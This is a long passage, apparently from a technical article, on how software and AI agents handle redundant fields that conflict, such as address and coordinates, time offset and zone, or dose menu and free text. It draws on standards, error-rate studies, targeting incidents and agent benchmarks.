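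Finally, the request can record provenance beside each value:

```
{ "destination": {
    "address": { "value": "Cambridge, Massachusetts",
                 "source": "typed" },
    "point":   { "value": [52.2053, 0.1218],
                 "source": "geocoded",
                 "input": "Cambridge" } } }
```

Labeling the coordinates with their `source` and `input` makes a conflict easy to resolve, though it doesn't prevent one. The `input` entry shows that the lookup never received the state. If someone later edits the saved address, the stored input no longer matches the new text, so software can discard the stale coordinates and look them up again. The code that sets a value has to write its label, because a language model that fills in `source` afterwards may guess.

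These designs can be used together. A shop that knows its customer typed the name can send only the name. If a shop also needs to send a pin, it can say where the pin came from and ask the courier to reject the request if the name and pin don't match.

### A time with an offset and a named zone

Software developers have worked out this problem in the most detail for timestamps. A timestamp can include both a UTC offset, the difference between local time and Coordinated Universal Time, and a named time zone such as Europe/Paris. Software can use the zone's rules to compute the offset on any date. Paris uses +01:00 in winter and +02:00 in summer.

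Take 10:00 on 1 July with the offset +01:00 and the zone Europe/Paris. The offset is wrong for July, so the two fields give different moments. Temporal, a set of date and time functions for JavaScript, lets the developer choose what happens. Deno's *Temporal.OffsetDisambiguationOptions* defines four settings:

| Setting | Rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| use | Follow the offset | 09:00 UTC, or 11:00 in Paris |
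| ignore | Follow the clock time and the zone | 08:00 UTC, or 10:00 in Paris |
| prefer | Follow the offset if it is valid in that zone at that time, otherwise the zone | 08:00 UTC, or 10:00 in Paris |
| reject | Accept the offset only if it is valid, otherwise return an error | Error |

"Ignore" and "prefer" give the same answer here, but they differ on the night the clocks go back. On 25 October 2026, 02:30 happens twice in Paris, first at +02:00 and then at +01:00. The offset is redundant on most days, but that night it is the only field that identifies which 02:30 is meant. For a timestamp of 02:30 with the offset +01:00, "prefer" keeps the offset and returns the second 02:30, which is 01:30 UTC. "Ignore" discards the offset and by default returns the first, which is 00:30 UTC.

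The default depends on where the value came from. According to documentation from TC39, the committee that maintains the JavaScript standard, the function that reads a new timestamp defaults to "reject", while the function that edits an existing one defaults to "prefer". A new timestamp may come from any program, and Temporal cannot determine which field is wrong. Jiff, a time library for Rust, also defaults to rejecting timestamps whose zone and offset conflict, so that it never silently chooses between them.

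An edit is different because Temporal computed the existing offset. Suppose a developer has the second 01:30 on a night when the clocks go back and changes the minutes to 45. With "prefer", the result is the second 01:45. If the function dropped the offset, this 15-minute edit could move the time by almost an hour. If the developer instead changes the hour to 0, the old offset is no longer valid, and "prefer" replaces it without raising an error, which would be pointless because the developer made no mistake.

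Neither default suits every use. TC39's example is Brazil, which abolished daylight saving time in 2019. Suppose that in 2018 someone in São Paulo stored a meeting for 10:00 on 15 January 2020, with the expected offset of −02:00. After the change, the correct offset was −03:00. "Use" moves the meeting to 09:00 on the wall clock, while "ignore" and "prefer" keep it at 10:00, when people will arrive. For most future appointments, the person meant the clock time and place, and software calculated the expected offset from the rules in force when the appointment was stored.

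For a log entry of a past payment, "use" is usually the right choice, because the payment happened at one moment and later corrections to the zone's rules shouldn't move it. This assumes the software took the clock time and the offset from the same reading. If a programmer hard-coded "+01:00" in winter and never changed it, the July entries will be off by an hour under "use", and the zone is more reliable.

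For some appointments, no setting works. If the São Paulo meeting was a call with a London office, both sides expected 10:00 in Brazil to be noon in Britain. After the change, those times no longer match, so one side has to accept a different local time, and software can't determine which side from a timestamp.

Temporal checks redundant fields when it accepts a value and then stores only what it needs, so the value's offset and time zone can't disagree afterwards. In TC39's *Proposal proposal-temporal*, the constructor for a time with a zone takes an exact moment, a zone and an optional calendar, but no offset. Software computes the offset from the moment and the zone. MDN's *Temporal.ZonedDateTime.prototype.offset* confirms that a developer can't set it directly.

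### Letting the sender say that a mismatch matters

The settings above belong to the program that reads the timestamp, but the program that writes it can also affect how conflicts are handled. *RFC 9557* (Sharma and Bormann, 2024), the internet standard for timestamps with a zone attached, lets the sender mark the zone as critical with an exclamation mark, as in `[!Europe/Paris]`. If a critical zone contradicts the offset, the receiving program must treat the timestamp as erroneous and either reject it or handle the error another way, such as by asking the user.

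Without the mark, the program may do the same, but it may also drop the zone and read the timestamp as 10:00 at +01:00. Two programs can then both comply with the standard even though one books the meeting for 09:00 UTC and the other, using Temporal's default, returns an error. If the local time matters, the sender should therefore include the mark, which adds only one character.

The sender can also avoid the conflict by writing the time in UTC with the suffix Z, as in `08:00Z[Europe/Paris]`. The timestamp then doesn't specify a local offset, so the receiver computes the local time from the zone. This works well for a fixed moment but badly for a future local time, such as a dentist appointment at 10:00 next year, because the sender has to convert 10:00 to UTC using rules that might change before the appointment. Sharma and Bormann leave such future local times outside the standard.

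Sharma and Bormann's standard forbids copying an offset into the brackets meant for a time zone, as in `+01:00[+01:00]`, and this rule bears directly on agents. A developer who has only an offset may be tempted to copy it when a program insists on a zone in brackets. The copy adds no information, but it falsely indicates that the offset never changes. If software then adds six months to midnight on 1 January in Paris, the result will be off by an hour.

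Any schema that requires two descriptions of one target gives agents a reason to invent one of them. An agent that has only a place name will have to come up with coordinates if the form won't submit without them. A courier that can manage with one field should make the other optional. Otherwise, it will receive invented values that look like independent evidence.

### Emergency locations and medical records

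Other standards make different compromises because an error costs more, or because the two fields don't carry quite the same information.

RFC 5491, from 2009, covers location data such as the location a phone sends with an emergency call. This data can contain coordinates, a civic address (country, city, street, floor and so on), or both. The standard discourages senders from putting several descriptions in one location. If they do, the descriptions must come from the same source, at the same time, by the same method, and should refer to the same place. Senders typically combine coordinates with a floor number, because each supplies information the other lacks.

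This rule restricts where the location data comes from, whereas a courier might limit how many metres apart the fields can be. It forbids a sender from combining a fresh satellite fix and an address registered three years ago into one location, even if the two are close. A message can still contain several separate locations, and the standard sets their order of priority. This suits emergencies, because a dispatcher needs somewhere to send the ambulance and can't wait for the phone to send a corrected message.

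HL7 FHIR, a standard for exchanging medical records, deliberately allows a diagnosis to have both codes from medical vocabularies and a text description. The text holds what the clinician entered or meant, because a code may be too coarse or may not exist. Each code can also have a flag showing that the user picked it directly, for example from a list, so a reader can tell the clinician's choice from a translation that software added later.

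In practice, free text and structured fields sometimes disagree, including in prescriptions. The text is often better evidence of what the clinician meant, but software that checks for drug interactions uses the codes. FHIR's structure makes a mismatch easier to trace but doesn't prevent it. Deleting the text would remove the disagreement, but would also remove details that no code expresses.

Designers of agents could borrow another feature of FHIR. Many records include a human-readable summary with a status that shows how it relates to the structured data. The status "generated" means that software produced the whole summary from that data. A different status means that the summary may contain additional information.

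### What a person approves and what a tool executes

Agents' tools often have one field that the software acts on and another for a person to read. In Playwright MCP, a Microsoft program that lets agents operate a web browser, the click tool has taken a readable description, such as "Cancel order button", and an exact reference to an element in the latest page snapshot, such as "e27". The tool clicks the element with that reference, and the description is used to get permission for the click.

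The model writes both. If it describes the cancel button but passes the reference for "Delete account", a person who approves "Cancel order button" has approved a deletion. An agent app may display the reference too, but "e27" means nothing to the person reading it. A safer tool would look up the element in the page and show that element's own label. (A dishonest website can still mislabel its buttons, so this protects against the model's mistakes and not against the site's.)

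Even an exact reference may lead to the wrong place. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source applications whose agents operate screens. In one failure, an agent sending a WhatsApp message clicked at the position of the send button, but its own transparent status window covered that spot and received the click, so the message was never sent. The tool hadn't checked which window was in front. In 119 of the 335 failures, the software did the wrong thing and no signal stopped it. The researchers also found errors in locating the target on screen in 38 per cent of the applications.

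Conflicts between fields matter more when an agent makes payments. Google and its partners published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Its first version lets a user authorise a purchase with an "intent mandate", which contains a plain-language description of what they want and some structured limits: permitted merchants, specific products, whether the purchase must be refundable, and an expiry time. The shopping agent writes the description, and the user confirms it.

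The description and the structured limits can disagree. Suppose the description says "red high-top basketball shoes that I can return", and the agent leaves the refund requirement unset. The person has read and confirmed the description, but software that enforces only the structured limits will accept a final-sale pair. A "cart mandate", used when the person is present, makes this less likely because the person approves the actual items and price the merchant has put in the cart.

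Software should generate the approval message from the data the tool will act on. In the shoe example, it would build the approval screen from the structured limits, and the person would see "Returns: not required" before confirming. For the parcel, the courier's tool would build its message from the place reference it will use, so a person expecting Massachusetts would read "Cambridge, England" and object. If the model wrote the message from the conversation instead, the message could read "Massachusetts" while the coordinates were for England.

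The approval also has to apply only to those exact values. If the reference or the limits change after the person agrees, the tool should request approval again.

This principle has two difficulties. First, some wishes have no structured field. No setting in the mandate captures "old school" shoes, so that phrase can only remain as text, and the screen should show it separately as guidance that no software will enforce. Second, generating a readable description can introduce errors. An approval screen that turns a pin into an address depends on a lookup, and Padilla's test showed why developers shouldn't rely on the result alone. Showing the pin on a map as well gives the person a chance to notice a wrong address.

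### Which schemas language models can use

A design that looks clean to a developer may be hard for a model to fill in. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote a set of tools in up to 32 forms that could carry out exactly the same actions. They gave 11 models the same 2,748 tasks with each form they tested. Success ranged from zero to 97 per cent depending only on the form.

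The result matters most for the rule "exactly one of address or point". JSON Schema, the usual language for describing a tool's inputs, expresses this rule with the keyword `oneOf`. Liu and colleagues left `oneOf` out of their experiments, saying that the parsers that turn a model's output into a tool call don't support it reliably. They don't report how often parsers fail, so developers should test the one they use.

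As a substitute, they gave the model one object for each alternative and had it fill exactly one. In the hardest version, a single tool had about 14 alternatives, and the success rate of Qwen3-4B, a small model, fell from 77 per cent to about 3 per cent. Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3.5-27B each lost two or three points, while Qwen3.5-9B lost 47 points and produced malformed calls in about a quarter of requests. With groups of roughly four alternatives, Qwen3-4B lost 19 points instead of 74. A courier's form has only two alternatives, which should be easier still, but the study did not test that.

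A courier can avoid the problem by offering two tools, one that books by address and one that books by point, each with a single required field for the destination. Liu and colleagues found that splitting tools largely preserved success, but merging all of a domain's tools into one lowered it by a median of 19 points. The courier's server should still reject calls with extra fields, regardless of the schema.

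The design with a lookup and a reference also did fairly well. Liu and colleagues tested a version in which the agent first converts the user's value into a reference, then passes only the reference. Models that could handle the extra call scored at least as well as with the original tools. Recording provenance requires a small nested object for each value, and wrapping some of a tool's inputs in an object changed success by at most four points for any of the nine open models. Both results are encouraging, but the experiments had no conflicting values, so they show whether a model can fill in the fields but not whether it picks the right city.

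Schemas also affect which tool an agent picks. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) gave five models a choice between tools that did the same job and differed in one respect. When an email tool called its recipient field "recipient_id" instead of "to", the models chose it only 1 to 10 per cent of the time. When the field was called "receiver", they chose the tool close to half the time. The models may have avoided "recipient_id" because it suggests an internal identifier, which they don't have. For a tool that creates issues in a software project, the models chose versions with separate fields over versions with one grouped object in at least 93 per cent of trials.

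An agent may therefore pass over a courier tool that asks for `place_ref`, or wraps each value in an object with its source, and choose one that takes a bare address and bare coordinates. Li and colleagues found that all five models chose the compatible tool when a request needed something that only one schema could accept, so models don't simply favour shorter schemas. Still, a developer who wants an agent to use the safer tool should remove the other one from the list.

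Developers can test a schema on real requests before committing to it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a sample of about 100 tasks ranked the forms for a given model almost as well as the full set did, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Instructions generated from the schema alone were a worse guide. Some models could follow a calling convention in isolation but failed to follow it in the middle of a task.

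### Losing the error check

A serious objection to this approach is that a request whose fields cannot disagree may still contain an error, with no conflict to reveal it. Sharma and Bormann note that the extra information in a timestamp's time zone usually isn't enough to resolve an inconsistency, but it can reveal one and prompt someone to find out more.

The usefulness of a second field depends on whether its errors are independent of the first field's. If people type the wrong city in 1 per cent of requests, a courier that relies on the city name alone sends 10 parcels in 1,000 to the wrong place. If people also drop a pin, which is wrong 1 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, the courier can reject every request in which the two fields conflict. It then stops about 20 requests in 1,000, and a parcel goes to the wrong place only if both fields are wrong in the same way, which happens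 at most once in 10,000 requests.

If software computes the pin from the typed name, this protection disappears. The pin repeats the person's mistake, both fields agree, and the same 10 parcels go astray. Removing a derived field therefore makes it almost no harder to catch the person's mistakes, but removing a field that the person supplied separately can make it much harder.

Designers can often keep the check and still send one value. The form can collect both fields, compare them while the person is there to correct a mismatch, and pass on only the result, much as banks compare a payee's name before they pay by account number. Another way is to use check digits. An international bank account number includes two digits that software computes from the rest, so a single mistyped digit makes the number invalid. Because the check digits can't identify a different account, the bank never has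 to choose between two payees.

A form can also compute a redundant value and display it instead of asking the person to type it. If someone picks 12 May 2027 for a dinner, the form can show "Wednesday 12 May 2027". The software derives the weekday from the date, so the two always agree, and a person who meant Friday can notice the mistake. This check only works if somebody reads the display. When a travel agency's software submits bookings overnight, nobody does, so the agency should include the weekday its customer gave as a separate field, and the booking tool should reject a mismatch.

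## How often each kind of field is wrong

Measured error rates don't support a single default rule that favours names, numbers or coordinates, because errors depend mostly on how somebody produced the value. Clerks who copy figures from a form get about 1 in 350 wrong, while researchers who have to find figures in medical records get about 1 in 15 wrong.

Counts of conflicts also don't show how often each field is wrong. Suppose names are wrong in a share *a* of requests, coordinates are wrong in a share *b*, and both are rarely wrong at once. The two fields then conflict in about *a* + *b* of requests. A conflict rate of 1 per cent could come almost entirely from wrong names or almost entirely from wrong coordinates. To estimate *a* and *b* separately, someone has to check the values against the original form or the site, or with the person who wrote them.

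### Countries and coordinates in wildlife records

The Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF) collects records of where people have found plants and animals. Many records give both a country and coordinates, so they describe one site twice. GBIF compares the two automatically:

1. The software reads the coordinates and, if necessary, converts them to the reference system that GPS uses.
2. It checks whether the point lies in the stated country.
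3. If the point lies elsewhere, the software tests whether changing a sign or swapping latitude and longitude would move it into that country. If so, GBIF uses the altered coordinates and labels the record, for example "presumed negated longitude".
4. If no such change works, GBIF keeps the coordinates and labels the record "country coordinate mismatch".
5. If the record has coordinates but no country, GBIF fills in the country from the coordinates.

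The publisher's original values stay available for download. According to GBIF's *issues and flags*, a search for records with coordinates leaves out mismatches by default but includes repaired records, so a wrong repair reaches users more easily than an unresolved conflict.

Some repairs are very convincing. iDigBio, a database of museum specimens, received a record from the United States with the coordinates −87.646166, 41.89542. As written, the point is in Antarctica, but swapping the two numbers puts it in Chicago.

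GBIF (2017) listed 5,621,931 records with a country mismatch, and GBIF's *Occurrence Download* (2020) listed 408,637 with a presumed sign error. GBIF passed one billion records in 2018, so country mismatches made up between 0.5 and 1 per cent of the total, and presumed sign errors less than 0.05 per cent. The rates were lower in *A globally synthesised and flagged bee occurrence dataset and cleaning workflow*, which covers about 18 million records. Its software flagged 22,477 country mismatches, about 1 in 800 records, and corrected 2,267 swapped pairs, about 1 in 8,000.

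GBIF's repair assumes that the country is right, and it sometimes damages good coordinates. On GBIF's bug tracker, mblissett (2016) reported in *Records have their longitude negated incorrectly* that the software was changing the sign of correct longitudes near 0°, especially around Spain. It also moved some records from Queen Maud Land, the part of Antarctica that Norway claims, to Norway. A publisher who writes "Norway" for a find in Queen Maud Land has arguably made no mistake in either field. In *Indexing*, ahahn (2015) passed on a similar complaint that GBIF had moved Antarctic trawl catches from the eastern hemisphere to the western one.

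mblissett suggested leaving the longitude alone within about 30° of the Greenwich meridian. A lost minus sign at Cambridge, Massachusetts, moves a point thousands of kilometres, but a wrong sign on the longitude of Cambridge, England, moves it only 17 kilometres, and it stays in England. A check against the country would miss that error, although a check against the city boundary would find it.

In *How Global Is the Global Biodiversity Information Facility?*, Yesson, Brewer and colleagues (2007) give some idea of how often a repair only appears to work. They compared the coordinates in 630,871 records of legumes, the pea and bean family, with the regions where specialists had recorded each species. About 16 per cent of the coordinates fell outside those regions, mostly in the sea just off a coast. Changing a sign or swapping latitude and longitude moved 40 per cent of these failures into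 a valid region.

But only 17 per cent of the failures were more than half a degree from a valid region. So more than half of the apparent repairs moved points that were already close to one, and rounding is a more likely explanation for those than a lost sign. On the east coast of the UK, for example, changing the sign moved points well inland, where they passed the test for the wrong reason.

A mismatch can also be a false alarm. *A distribution and taxonomic reference dataset of Geranium in the New World* reports that 50 flagged GBIF records were checked and all lay very close to a border, with errors of mostly a few hundred metres. An error can also go unflagged when the field it would be checked against is empty. Hirsch, in *Issue 18240*, reported a record whose latitude and longitude had been swapped. The coordinates were obviously wrong but raised no warning because the record had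 no country. It did include the words "Atlantic Ocean", but the software hardly used them.

### Names that lead to the wrong place

Names also cause errors. *Butterflies (Lepidoptera: Papilionoidea) of Georgia (Caucasus)* excludes records from the US state of Georgia and from New Georgia Island in the Pacific that GBIF had listed under the country of Georgia.

How far a lookup misses depends on what somebody wrote. When Padilla looked up street addresses in Puerto Rico, the result was more than 10 kilometres out in about 1 case in 800. Looser descriptions do much worse. *Filling knowledge gaps in insect conservation by leveraging genetic data* describes a test on insect records that already had coordinates. Software looked up each written description of the site, and 75 per cent of the results fell within 27 kilometres of the recorded point. The other quarter missed by more, which is enough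 to put a parcel in another town. (Some of the recorded points may have been wrong too.)

Language models can use the surrounding text to work out which place a name refers to. *Should We Ask an LLM?*, by Welscher, Smith and colleagues, tested nine open models on 4,381 place names from local news articles. Each model read the article and gave the place's country, state or province, and county. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of places it finds.

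| Level | Best model's F1 | Largest model's F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| State or province | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| County | 0.87 | 0.58 |

The largest model had 42 billion parameters and did worst at every level, so size alone did not predict accuracy. On average, the models missed 90 per cent of the mentions of places in Gori, a municipality in the country of Georgia, possibly because they mistook the country for the US state. About three quarters of the place names were in North America. None of the nine models was a leading commercial model, so an agent built on a current leading commercial model may do better.

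Welscher and colleagues warn that giving a lookup service a model's guess at the county could make the result worse than giving it only the country. For the same reason, an agent shouldn't write coordinates from memory. It would have to choose the right place, with error rates like those above, and then recall the numbers correctly, and a wrong result would still look as precise as a GPS reading.

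### Prescriptions that contradict themselves

An electronic prescription usually has structured fields, such as a dose that the doctor picks from a menu, and a box for free text. In a 2010 paper, Matvey Palchuk and colleagues reviewed 2,914 electronic prescriptions that contained free text and found that one part contradicted another in 16.1 per cent of them. They judged that 83.8 per cent of these discrepancies could harm the patient and that 16.8 per cent could lead to a hospital admission or death. Conflicts over the dose, the route (by mouth or by injection, for example) or a complicated schedule were the most likely to be severe.

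Hardeep Singh and colleagues found a much lower rate. Over four months, 33 pharmacists reported inconsistencies between the structured fields and the free text in 532 of 55,992 prescriptions, or about 1 per cent, according to HealthDay's *Computerized Prescription Order Errors a Risk for Patients*. The study's abstract, *Prescription errors and outcomes related to inconsistent information* (2009), reports that the fields conflicted most often about the dose and that about 20 per cent of the errors could have caused moderate to severe harm.

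Palchuk's team looked only at prescriptions with free text, the only ones where this conflict can occur. Singh's total covers every prescription and counts only the conflicts that pharmacists noticed and reported. Developers should therefore expect a rate closer to 16 per cent among requests that use a form's notes box, at least if the form's menus are as awkward as those in hospital software.

Awkward menus also help explain which field was right. *A Preliminary Scoping Review of the Impact of e-Prescribing on Pharmacists* describes systems whose menus lacked the right directions, forcing doctors to choose ones they didn't intend. The doctors then wrote what they meant in the notes, so the text shows their intent in those prescriptions, though pharmacy staff sometimes missed it. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that errors often occurred when prescribers typed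 free-text instructions. That doesn't mean the text is less reliable than the menu choice, since a doctor who types a correction creates a conflict by doing so.

These rates can't support a rule such as "trust the notes", because they measure how often the two fields contradict each other, and only the prescriber knows which field is right. If the menu reads "once daily" and the note reads "twice daily", a pharmacist has to phone the prescriber.

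### Typing errors and check digits

Researchers who study data entry can tell which value is wrong because they have the original form. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) combined results from 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008, leaving out a few outliers.

| Method | Errors per 10,000 fields |
| --- | --- |
| Two people type each form and a third settles differences | 14 |
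| One person types each form | 29 |
| Software scans the forms | 74 |
| Staff find the values in medical records | 657 |

Copying a value is fairly safe, but finding and interpreting one is about 20 times riskier. Error rates vary widely around these averages. For one person typing, they ranged from 4 to 650 errors per 10,000 fields. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* covers four research sites that used the same system, typed their data twice and counted the errors this exposed. One site had 212 errors in 1.4 million values and another had 22,479 in 1.1 million, a rate about 140 times higher. A developer who needs an error rate for the probability formula should therefore measure it on their own form.

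In *Preventing Human Error* (2011), Kimberly Barchard and Larry Pace randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to one of three methods of data entry: typing the data once, typing it once and checking it by eye, or typing it twice and resolving the differences. Each student entered 30 data sheets. Those who checked by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who typed everything twice, and did not do significantly better than those who never checked. Garza's averages show only a twofold difference, but they come from different studies with different staff and forms, so the experiment is better evidence of what double entry does. However, it tested students, not trained clerks.

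Barchard and Pace also found that only 0.06 per cent of the errors were blank or outside the allowed range. A form that rejects impossible values will miss nearly all typing errors, since a mistyped age of 46 is as plausible as the true age of 64. More specific checks find more errors. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* compared electronic checks with re-reading questionnaires at random. Random re-reading found 1 mistake in 800 questionnaires. The electronic checks found 11 real mistakes about age in 416 questionnaires, but the other 405 ages were right.

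Check digits work better because they test a relationship that random errors usually break. Payment cards use the Luhn algorithm. For the number 4527, the algorithm doubles every other digit, starting from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9, which gives 5, 2, 1 and 4. These add up to 12, so the check digit is 8, which brings the total to 20, a multiple of 10. The full number is 45278. If someone types 42578, the total is 26 and the software rejects it.

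The method catches every single-digit error and every swap of two neighbouring digits, except 09 for 90 or the reverse. In 1969 the Dutch mathematician Jacobus Verhoeff found that about 79 per cent of errors in the numbers he studied changed one digit and about 10 per cent swapped two neighbours. An unrelated number still passes the check 1 time in 10. The two check digits in an international bank account number reduce that to about 1 in 97.

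A failed check doesn't show which digit is wrong. In a 16-digit card number, changing any one of the digits to the right value makes the number valid again, so there are at least 16 possible repairs and no basis for choosing one. A check digit also can't catch a number that somebody copied correctly from the wrong source. The account number that scammers sent Studco belonged to a real account, so it would have passed.

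### Values that agents fill in

Agents often put the wrong value in a field, but rarely a value of the wrong type. In *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026), a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote example tasks and tool calls for seven sets of tools, and a second model graded 391 records. All the arguments (the values that fill a tool's inputs) were right in 42 per cent of the records, and only some were right in 57 per cent. Wrong values were the most common fault, affecting 223 records, compared with 31 for values of the wrong type and 11 for wrong field names.

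More complicated tools produced more errors. The tools for Git, a system that tracks changes to software, averaged 11 inputs each and had the lowest argument scores. The input "ref" appeared in seven Git tools with different meanings. The scenarios were invented and a model judged them, although a judge from another company agreed that wrong values were the main fault.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, tested stronger models on 293 calls to cloud-networking tools with known right answers. With three examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 filled in every value correctly in 34.5 per cent of calls and GPT-5.4 in 41.3 per cent. Scored field by field, they got about 79 and 81 out of 100. On another benchmark, xLAM, both models got 83.6 per cent of calls fully right. Newer models have since replaced both, so these rates are probably out of date, but the kind of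 error is informative. In a check of seven leading models, only 2.1 per cent of the failed calls broke the tool's schema, and the rest were well formed but wrong.

In one task, a user asks for a database's performance between 03:00 and 09:00 Beijing time, but the tool expects UTC, so the correct start time is 19:00 the previous day. If a model copies "03:00" into the field, the start time is eight hours off, but format checks won't catch the error because "03:00" is a valid time.

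When a model fills in a field, its errors are more like those researchers make with medical records than like typing errors, because the model has to find the value or derive it from something else. Yu and colleagues report that picking the wrong field from an earlier tool's output, or the wrong item from a list, is a frequent failure. So when an agent has filled in one of two conflicting fields and the person typed the other, the agent should suspect its own value first.

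Developers who run their own models may be able to catch some of these errors before sending the call. Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity just before it wrote each value. Given one right value and one wrong one, the classifier picked out the wrong one about 98.6 per cent of the time. On a different set of tasks, this fell to 77 per cent for one model and 71 per cent for another, so each developer would have to train a classifier on their own tools.

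### Two attacks that followed the wrong field

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew meant to hit a government intelligence building about 400 metres away, which Taliban fighters had reportedly occupied. The crew had the building's coordinates and a spoken description.

General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, presented the military's findings that November. The coordinates were right, but the crew had left their planned orbit because they believed someone had fired a missile at them, and the targeting system was less accurate at that distance. When they entered the coordinates, the system pointed to an open field more than 300 metres from the intended building. The crew looked for the nearest large building that fitted the description and found the hospital.

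Later the aircraft moved closer and the system pointed to the correct building, but by then the crew had settled on the description and no longer relied on the coordinates. Just before firing, they sent their headquarters the position of the building they were about to attack. Headquarters had the hospital's coordinates on a list of protected sites, but nobody there noticed that the two matched.

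In the other case the coordinates were wrong and the aircrew followed them. On 5 December 2001, north of Kandahar, an American air controller used a handheld GPS receiver to work out the position of a Taliban outpost. According to a defence official quoted by *The Washington Post* in March 2002, the receiver's battery died before he could pass the result to a B-52 bomber. He changed the battery and read out the coordinates on the screen, not knowing that the receiver displayed its own position when it restarted. The bomb killed three American soldiers and five of their Afghan allies.

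The coordinates were correctly formatted and gave an accurate position, but their meaning had changed. Minutes earlier, the controller had given another aircraft the outpost's position in degrees, minutes and seconds, while the B-52 needed decimal degrees. Converting the two sets to the same format and comparing them would have revealed the error, as would comparing the B-52's coordinates with the controller's own location.

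A rule that always preferred coordinates would have saved the hospital at Kunduz once the aircraft was back in range, but it would have changed nothing near Kandahar. A rule that preferred descriptions would have failed at Kunduz. In both cases somebody had a second value that disagreed with the first, and comparing the two would have given a reason to hold fire.

### Which mistakes an agent can repair

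An agent can notice many more mistakes than it can safely correct.

| Mistake | How an agent can notice it | Can it recover the right value? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost minus sign or swapped coordinates | The point is far from the named place, and one change puts it there | Usually |
| Lookup that dropped part of the name | The log or the returned label differs from the typed text | Usually, by looking up the full text |
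| Time in the wrong zone | The gap equals the difference between the zones | Often |
| 0, 0 in place of a missing location | The exact value | No, but it can treat the field as empty |
| One wrong digit in an account number | The check digit fails | No, several repairs fit |
| Menu and note with different doses | The two fields differ | No, the prescriber has to say |
| Sender's own position in place of the target's | It matches the sender's location | No, unless someone kept the earlier value |
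| Valid number for the wrong account | The name on the account differs | No |

The repairable mistakes change a value in a known way that software can reverse. The agent still needs to rule out a coincidental match, which is easier when the other field is more precise. If the coordinates are a random point on Earth, one of the three possible sign changes would place them in the United States up to 6 per cent of the time, because the country covers about 1.9 per cent of the globe. For Cambridge, Massachusetts, the chance is about one in nine million. GBIF often has only a country to compare with, which is one reason its repairs go wrong, while a courier with a city or street address can be much more confident.

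The original point should also be far from the place named in the other field. If it is just outside that place, rounding or a rough boundary explains the gap better than a lost sign, as it did for many of the legume records. An agent that repairs a value should keep the original beside it, as GBIF does. The complaint about the Antarctic trawls was easy to confirm because the record still had the publisher's longitudes.

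## Whether AI agents notice conflicts, and what they do

An agent can restore a lost minus sign, or ask about a wrong dose, only if it notices that two fields disagree. In most published tests, the models often missed conflicts and often went ahead even when the conflict was visible. Most of those models are older than today's. In the look-or-ask tests by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, the newest Claude and GPT models never acted when a user's claim contradicted the record, so current agents may do better.

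### A true email address and a false name

Part of KC-Bench, by Lyu and colleagues, comes closest to testing a conflict between redundant fields. In 93 of its tasks, a simulated customer of an online shop gives the right email address for an account but the wrong name. The shop's policy requires agents to check that the email, name and zip code agree before they reveal private details or change an order, but it includes no warning to expect a conflict. An agent passes if it points out the mismatch and protects the account.

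| Model | Tasks passed (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12 |

Each model tried each task once, so a gap of a few points between two models means little.

Agents were no better at noticing obvious mismatches than subtle ones. They did as badly when "lee jack" gave the address SimMaria@example.com as when he gave the more plausible limjack@example.com. If they had been comparing the two fields and making mistakes, they should have missed the plausible mismatch more often. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the agents had no reliable habit of comparing the fields. Agents also missed the mismatch about as often with one simple delivery question as with three returns and exchanges at once.

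GLM-4.5-Air spent an average of 190 seconds on each of these tasks, about four times as long as Claude Haiku 4.5, but passed far fewer. The researchers recommend putting identity checks in the lookup tool instead of relying on the model. A few lines of code there could compare the names every time.

Some agents noticed a conflict but then gave in to the user. In another part of KC-Bench, an assistant finds two phone numbers for a contact, one of them marked "Not in Use". GPT-5.1 was among the models that first rejected that number and then used it because the user insisted. An agent has to distinguish a user's preference from a factual claim. A user who insists on the pin gives good evidence of where they want a parcel sent, but insisting can't make a disconnected number work.

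Every KC-Bench task contains a conflict, so an agent that challenged every customer could score very well. The results also don't show how many honest customers an agent would delay.

### Sound tasks paired with flawed ones

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deal with that problem in *AGENTABSTAIN* by testing agents on pairs of tasks. The two tasks differ in one detail, so that the agent should carry out one but has a reason to refuse or ask about the other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chose at random would score at most 25 per cent.

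The researchers ran 17 models on the benchmark's 263 pairs of tasks, each made up of a sound task and a flawed one. The pairs cover eight types of flaw, including conflicting constraints in the request. On pairs of that type, agents did the sound task 90 per cent of the time but refrained from doing the flawed one only 41 per cent of the time.

The models differed widely. On pairs with conflicting constraints, Claude Opus 4.7 got 68.6 per cent right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 63.5 per cent. No other model passed 44 per cent, and GPT-4o scored lowest, at 14.6 per cent. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5 scored 43.5 per cent, GPT-5.4 18.8 per cent and GPT-5.5 40.6 per cent. Each type of flaw has between 30 and 39 pairs, so chance alone could move a model's score by about 15 points, much less than the 54-point gap between the highest and lowest scores.

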